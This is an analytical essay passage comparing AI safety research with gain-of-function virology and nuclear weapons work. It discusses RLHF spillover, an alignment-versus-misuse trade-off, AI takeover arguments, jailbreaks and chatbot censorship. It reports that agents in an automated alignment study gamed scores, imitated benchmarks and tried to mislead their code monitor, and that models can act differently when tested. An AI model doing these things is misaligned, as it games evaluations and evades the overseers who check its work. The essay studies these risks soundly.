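| Safety experiments on weapons | Accidental nuclear explosions | Weapons that are easier to deploy; designers kept in practice | Probably small; r_h unclear | Computer models, but only decades later | Yield limits, then a test ban |

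In all three fields, knowledge gained from research can be dangerous when it is reused. In virology and AI, the experiment itself can also do damage. RLHF is the only clear case where research added to the danger by making a product more popular, though making nuclear weapons safer may have had a similar but weaker effect.

The benefits often came late or were smaller than the researchers hoped. The follow-up work that justified RLHF needed much larger models, it is hard to name a health decision that depended on the ferret experiments, and Germany never tried to build the bomb that the American one was supposed to counter. The weapons experiments of 1960 and 1961 did better, probably because their designers started with a particular fault in a particular weapon.

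Someone who thinks alignment is a special case can still point to several differences.

### A protection that improves the product

One-point safety doesn't increase a bomb's yield, but RLHF changes the AI model itself, and that change is much of why people want to use it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that alignment techniques are essential for making AI behaviour predictable and useful. If they are right, a more careful researcher could not have avoided all of the spillover, because a system that does what its user intends is both the safety goal and the product.

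The American atomic bomb is a counterexample because it combined protection and danger in one object. It was supposed to protect people from a German bomb by being just as destructive. The oral polio vaccine is a milder counterexample, since it contains a weakened poliovirus that has, on rare occasions, regained its ability to paralyse people.

Much AI safety work also leaves the product no better, or makes it worse. Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge or abilities from a trained model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this can make models safer, but it also prevents some good uses of whatever it removes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which shows what a system can do, with alignment research, which has to show what nobody can make it do. A failure in 0.1% of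 cases therefore matters more to a safety claim than success in the other 99.9%. Finding those failures doesn't improve the model, though fixing them may make customers more willing to buy it.

This difference therefore holds for methods that teach a model to follow instructions, but it is weak or absent for work on removing an ability or finding failures.

### Paying customers

Companies and consumers pay for chatbots that understand what they want, which RLHF helps produce, whereas nobody buys a more transmissible virus. Nuclear research did have customers. Governments paid for bombs, and Joliot's team published partly in the hope of selling nuclear power. But one-point safety was not the reason any buyer wanted a bomb.

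Commercial demand raises both r_h and r_b, because a rival would soon have built the same thing and supplied the same protection. In the earlier example with 10 units of hazard and 6 of protection, the net change in risk falls from +3.2 when both shares are 0.2 to +0.4 when both are 0.9. Demand therefore reduces any one project's effect on risk, but it doesn't show whether the project does good or harm.

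The demand also favours some parts of alignment over others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that companies have an incentive to align AI with paying users, even if this weakens protection against misuse. They grant that bad publicity, liability and the threat of regulation also give companies reasons to prevent misuse. Even so, r_b is probably higher for work that makes a model obey its user than for work that protects other people from that user. Safety researchers who want to do work the market would not supply have a reason to choose the second kind.

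### Obedient to whom?

If alignment succeeds, the system follows the instructions of whoever controls it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine the problem this creates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task.

If alignment fails, the AGI has goals its designers did not intend. It might then take control from people if it could, because power and resources help with almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this argument credible, though not established. One objection is that more specialised methods usually serve a goal better than seeking power, but they reply that a very capable system could do both. Another objection is that an AI may act from a collection of habits instead of planning towards one goal. They think habits that formed because they worked could include seeking power.

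If alignment succeeds, the people who direct the AGI could use its abilities to dominate everyone else. A takeover needs a long plan, which nobody can carry out with a system that keeps pursuing other goals. Misalignment therefore gives some protection against deliberate misuse, though it is also dangerous in itself.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think alignment involves this trade-off by definition. If an AGI served the interests of every being with a moral claim, its owner couldn't use it to harm any of them. The trade-off also depends heavily on whether a system keeps the goals people gave it or follows their wishes as these change. A system with fixed goals is harder to redirect towards a new harmful purpose, but it may end up opposing what people later want.

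They think the trade-off is likely in practice because current methods are general tools. The training that makes a model honest can also make it dishonest, and a little further training can undo earlier safeguards. Anyone who can use a model can try a jailbreak. Using RLHF requires permission to train the model. Editing a model's internal activity requires a copy of the model, so only developers, people who steal one and people who download open-weight models can do it.

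Developers could train an AGI to resist misuse, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that a superhuman system with this as a firm goal would mostly succeed. But developers might align a system well enough to control it, yet not well enough to make it reliably refuse bad orders. Customers also may not want an assistant that resists them. And some safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals, which would also let someone replace good goals with bad ones.

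Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not conclude from this that alignment research should stop. It may be worth doing even if it always increases misuse, depending on the size of each effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 5% and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 8%. If the two outcomes can't both happen, the total risk falls from 22% to 13%.

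They would, however, shift effort toward robustness research, which makes a system's behaviour more stable without choosing what that behaviour should be. It therefore offers less help to someone with bad aims, though it could also lock in a badly chosen goal. They have similar hopes for methods that limit what an untrustworthy AI can do. Most of all they favour governance, such as outside risk assessments, clear liability and less racing between developers, because it can reduce both dangers. They also want papers on alignment methods to briefly assess how someone could misuse those methods.

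Ball and Hackemann make a similar argument about existing chatbots, where the misuse is censorship and manipulation. Chinese regulators reportedly require developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers also filter the text that models learn from. This can affect foreign models trained on Chinese text, and some of these models have censored themselves when asked questions in Simplified Chinese. In the United States, Elon Musk's company changed its Grok chatbot to fit his political views, apparently by editing the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation.

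These cases show misuse of control over AI, but not all of them show that alignment research made the misuse possible. Censors used keyword lists long before language models, and editing a chatbot's instructions takes little expertise. Training a model to refuse requests is closer to what alignment researchers developed. Ball and Hackemann themselves raise the objection that a government can censor AI without alignment methods, for example by banning a model. For this hazard, r_h is probably high for crude censorship and lower for a chatbot that subtly steers its users.

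They also reject the view that alignment should stop because adults have a right to information, which would make jailbreaks a way to protect freedom. They cite reported suicides that they attribute to missing or faulty safeguards, and argue that without alignment, criminals and terrorists could use AI more easily. They expect failures to cause more direct harm as systems act with less supervision. Their remedies are outside audits, better tests for censorship and political bias, and competition among models so that users can switch.

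Nuclear engineers have also designed dangerous machines to obey their owners. A use-control lock can stop a rogue officer from using a nuclear weapon without authorization, but it can't stop the government that holds the codes. The lock doesn't give that government any new uses for the weapon, whereas each improvement in an AI system's obedience lets its owner do more with it.

### Many small accelerations

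A laboratory escape happens on a particular day, and investigators can ask who was responsible. Safety research could instead speed up AI through many small contributions. If 50 safety projects each brought powerful AI a week closer, together they would bring it almost a year closer, though none would look important enough to review. The American policy of 2026 judges one project at a time, and a similar rule for AI would probably miss all 50.

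AI research differs from other fields less than it appears to. Small contributions can add up to harm in those fields too. Each fission paper of 1939 moved several governments a little closer to a bomb, and climate change comes from countless small emissions. AI research has also had ordinary accidents, such as the break-ins of 2026.

Small accelerations are also easier to make up for. If a project brings dangerous AI forward by one week but saves safety researchers three weeks of necessary work, they end up two weeks better prepared. A laboratory that starts a pandemic can't undo it by finishing a vaccine study early. But nobody can measure either effect of an AI project well, so a researcher can always claim that a project saved time on safety without bringing dangerous AI closer.

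### Knowledge and code

Szilard wanted to hold back a number, so the spread of knowledge is not a new problem either. But with software, less work remains once someone has the knowledge. A copy and a suitable computer are often enough, whereas the bomb needed factories and a huge workforce. In the 2026 biology trial, few of the novices could complete the laboratory steps, even with AI to help them.

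Publishing a training method is less dangerous for the most powerful systems, because training a leading model also requires a data centre. A few companies still control that stage, much as a few governments controlled plutonium production. The danger is greater with open-weight models, because others can apply the method to them without paying for the original training.

### Are there fewer safer substitutes?

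Flu researchers could learn a good deal from single proteins and weakened viruses. Alignment researchers may have more need of the dangerous models themselves, because findings about weak models may not hold for strong ones, and strong models could do some of the alignment research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes both reasons as part of a case for racing that it goes on to reject.

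The first reason has a parallel in virology, where defenders of the ferret experiments said that tests on separate parts of a virus could not show what the whole virus would do. The second reason, that more capable models could help with safety research, has no close parallel because a virus cannot do research. It also gives AI companies an argument for building more capable models in the name of safety, so the evidence for it deserves close scrutiny.

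### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes Anthropic's August 2026 experiment testing whether strong models can do alignment research. AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, found training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature, then five more worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, tried it on a small model and shared the result with the others. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

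The agents had to improve three to five safety benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

**closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)**

A model that scored 0.4 before training and 0.7 afterwards has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which is the nth root of their product for n benchmarks. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.33. The geometric mean therefore discourages methods that work on only one benchmark.

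Agents could not train on benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate AI monitor read their code before each run. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This check would not reject a method that made the model more capable.

For each of the ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also usually helped in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model holds conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. In a larger trial, teams of 12 agents spent a week on each of two models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together.

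Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting agents from a human idea did not improve their results. At the prices given, five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, excluding the cost of chips, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

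The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their ideas repeatedly, while people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest, and suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine the results.

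In an early test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable by one general index. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that raised the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for this score, so the model it trained may trail the released version by more on other measures.

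In one respect, these results weaken the claim that alignment has no safer substitutes, since most of the target models were small enough to be fairly harmless. But the model doing the research had to be a leading one. The skills it used, such as reading papers, writing training code and learning from failed experiments, are the same ones a company needs to automate capabilities research. Anthropic has released the agents' software so that others can align their own models. Someone could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of mathematics or hacking and keep much of the rest.

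The release probably has a high r_h, because companies have strong reasons to build such tools themselves. Chen and colleagues worry more about the pace of safety research relative to capabilities research. Their method needs failures that show up quickly on a test, and some of the worst may appear only after days of independent work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) likewise warns that automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. If so, the same tool could help both and still leave safety further behind.

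Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people on a less routine problem, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents could still measure their results on that task. Neither study shows that agents can decide which failures matter, or find one that nobody has thought to test for. The August study appears on Anthropic's blog under the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's phrase "well-characterized" describes the evidence better.

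### A research subject that can act

Virologists already work with a hazard that can escape and evolve, though a virus has no goals. Unlike a virus, an AI model can recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which makes its test results harder to trust. A capable agent can also look for a way around the barrier that contains it.

An AI that does research can also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these attempts, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In others, it imitated a benchmark in its training data or tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. None of the cheating that Chen and colleagues detected produced a method that the study reported, but they may have missed some. They also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

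Nuclear research also had an untrustworthy researcher, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Laboratories can screen staff, divide up information and check one person's work against another's. Such checks are less reassuring when the workers are copies of the same model. In the August study, Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the code, so the reviewer could have had the same blind spots as the researcher.

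The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests having AI agents do extensive experimental work on better ways to evaluate AI research, including ways to detect scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims. It also discusses how the plan changes if those agents might themselves be scheming. Vaccine researchers never have to consider whether a virus is hiding its aims from them. Of the proposed differences, this one seems the hardest to find a parallel for in the other fields, although it applies to capable agents and hardly at all to the small models in most alignment experiments.

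### Steam engines and ordinary engineering

Some people in AI safety think alignment may be fairly ordinary engineering. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has drawn a scale of how hard AI safety might be, from trivial to impossible. The steam engine, the Apollo programme and a famous unsolved problem in mathematics fall in between.

Early steam engines worked reasonably well but often exploded. Much of the work that made them safer was separate from the work that made them more powerful. Engineers improved safety valves and tested materials, and inspectors condemned cracked boilers. If AI safety is like this, researchers can build up layers of precautions and fix faults one by one without adding much to the danger.

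The separation was never complete, though. Stronger boilers could hold steam at higher pressure, which gave more power from a smaller engine. Thermodynamics helped engineers understand the risks, but it grew partly out of attempts to get more work from each ton of coal. Supporters of the ordinary-engineering view can accept this, because in most industries a safer product is also more useful, and people don't usually accuse its engineers of spreading danger. They can treat a model that makes fewer things up the same way, as a better model.

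Current models only partly fit this picture. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models tested often had lower safety scores. A model's knowledge of hazardous biology also seemed to have little to do with whether it refused dangerous requests on the subject. Among these models, safety and usefulness had not advanced together, at least without further work.

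The comparison also leaves out misuse. The owner of a steam engine could lose the engine and his life if the boiler exploded, so he had a reason to pay for a safer one. The user of an AI system may intend the harm or may never suffer from it. Safety and usefulness should advance together when failures hurt the customer, as made-up answers do, but there is less reason to expect this when they hurt someone else.

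Steam engineers could also learn from explosions for more than a century, because each one destroyed only a building or a ship and other people could investigate it. People who expect AI to fail in small ways first can hope to learn in the same way. The comparison is little reassurance to those who fear that the first serious failure of a very powerful system could leave no chance to learn from it.

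### Which safety work resembles gain-of-function research

The label "gain of function" fits best when researchers create a dangerous property in a model rather than expose one it already has. The same distinction applies to tests for dangerous abilities.

| Kind of AI safety work | Does it create a dangerous property on purpose? | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to be better at hacking or hazardous biology | Yes | Close |
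| Training a model to cheat or deceive, in order to study it | Yes | Close for a strong model, slight for a weak one |
| Testing an existing model with its filters off | No, but the test can cause harm | Partial |
| Automated alignment research | No, but the same software could pursue other goals | Partial |
| RLHF for helpfulness | No | Slight; the hazard comes from use and investment |
| Interpretability | No | Slight; the hazard comes from reuse |
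| Unlearning, robustness and studies of benchmarks | No | Hardly any |

The middle rows depend on how researchers set up the work. A test on simulated computers resembles a study of a virus that can't reproduce, but the same test with an open internet connection can harm people who never agreed to take part. An automated researcher that looks for ways to reduce deception does protective work, but if someone reversed the score, it would search for ways to make a model more deceptive, and the project would belong in the second row.

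The ratings can also change as models improve. If researchers take an experiment that is harmless on a small model and repeat it on a leading one, it may need the kind of review that virologists now face.
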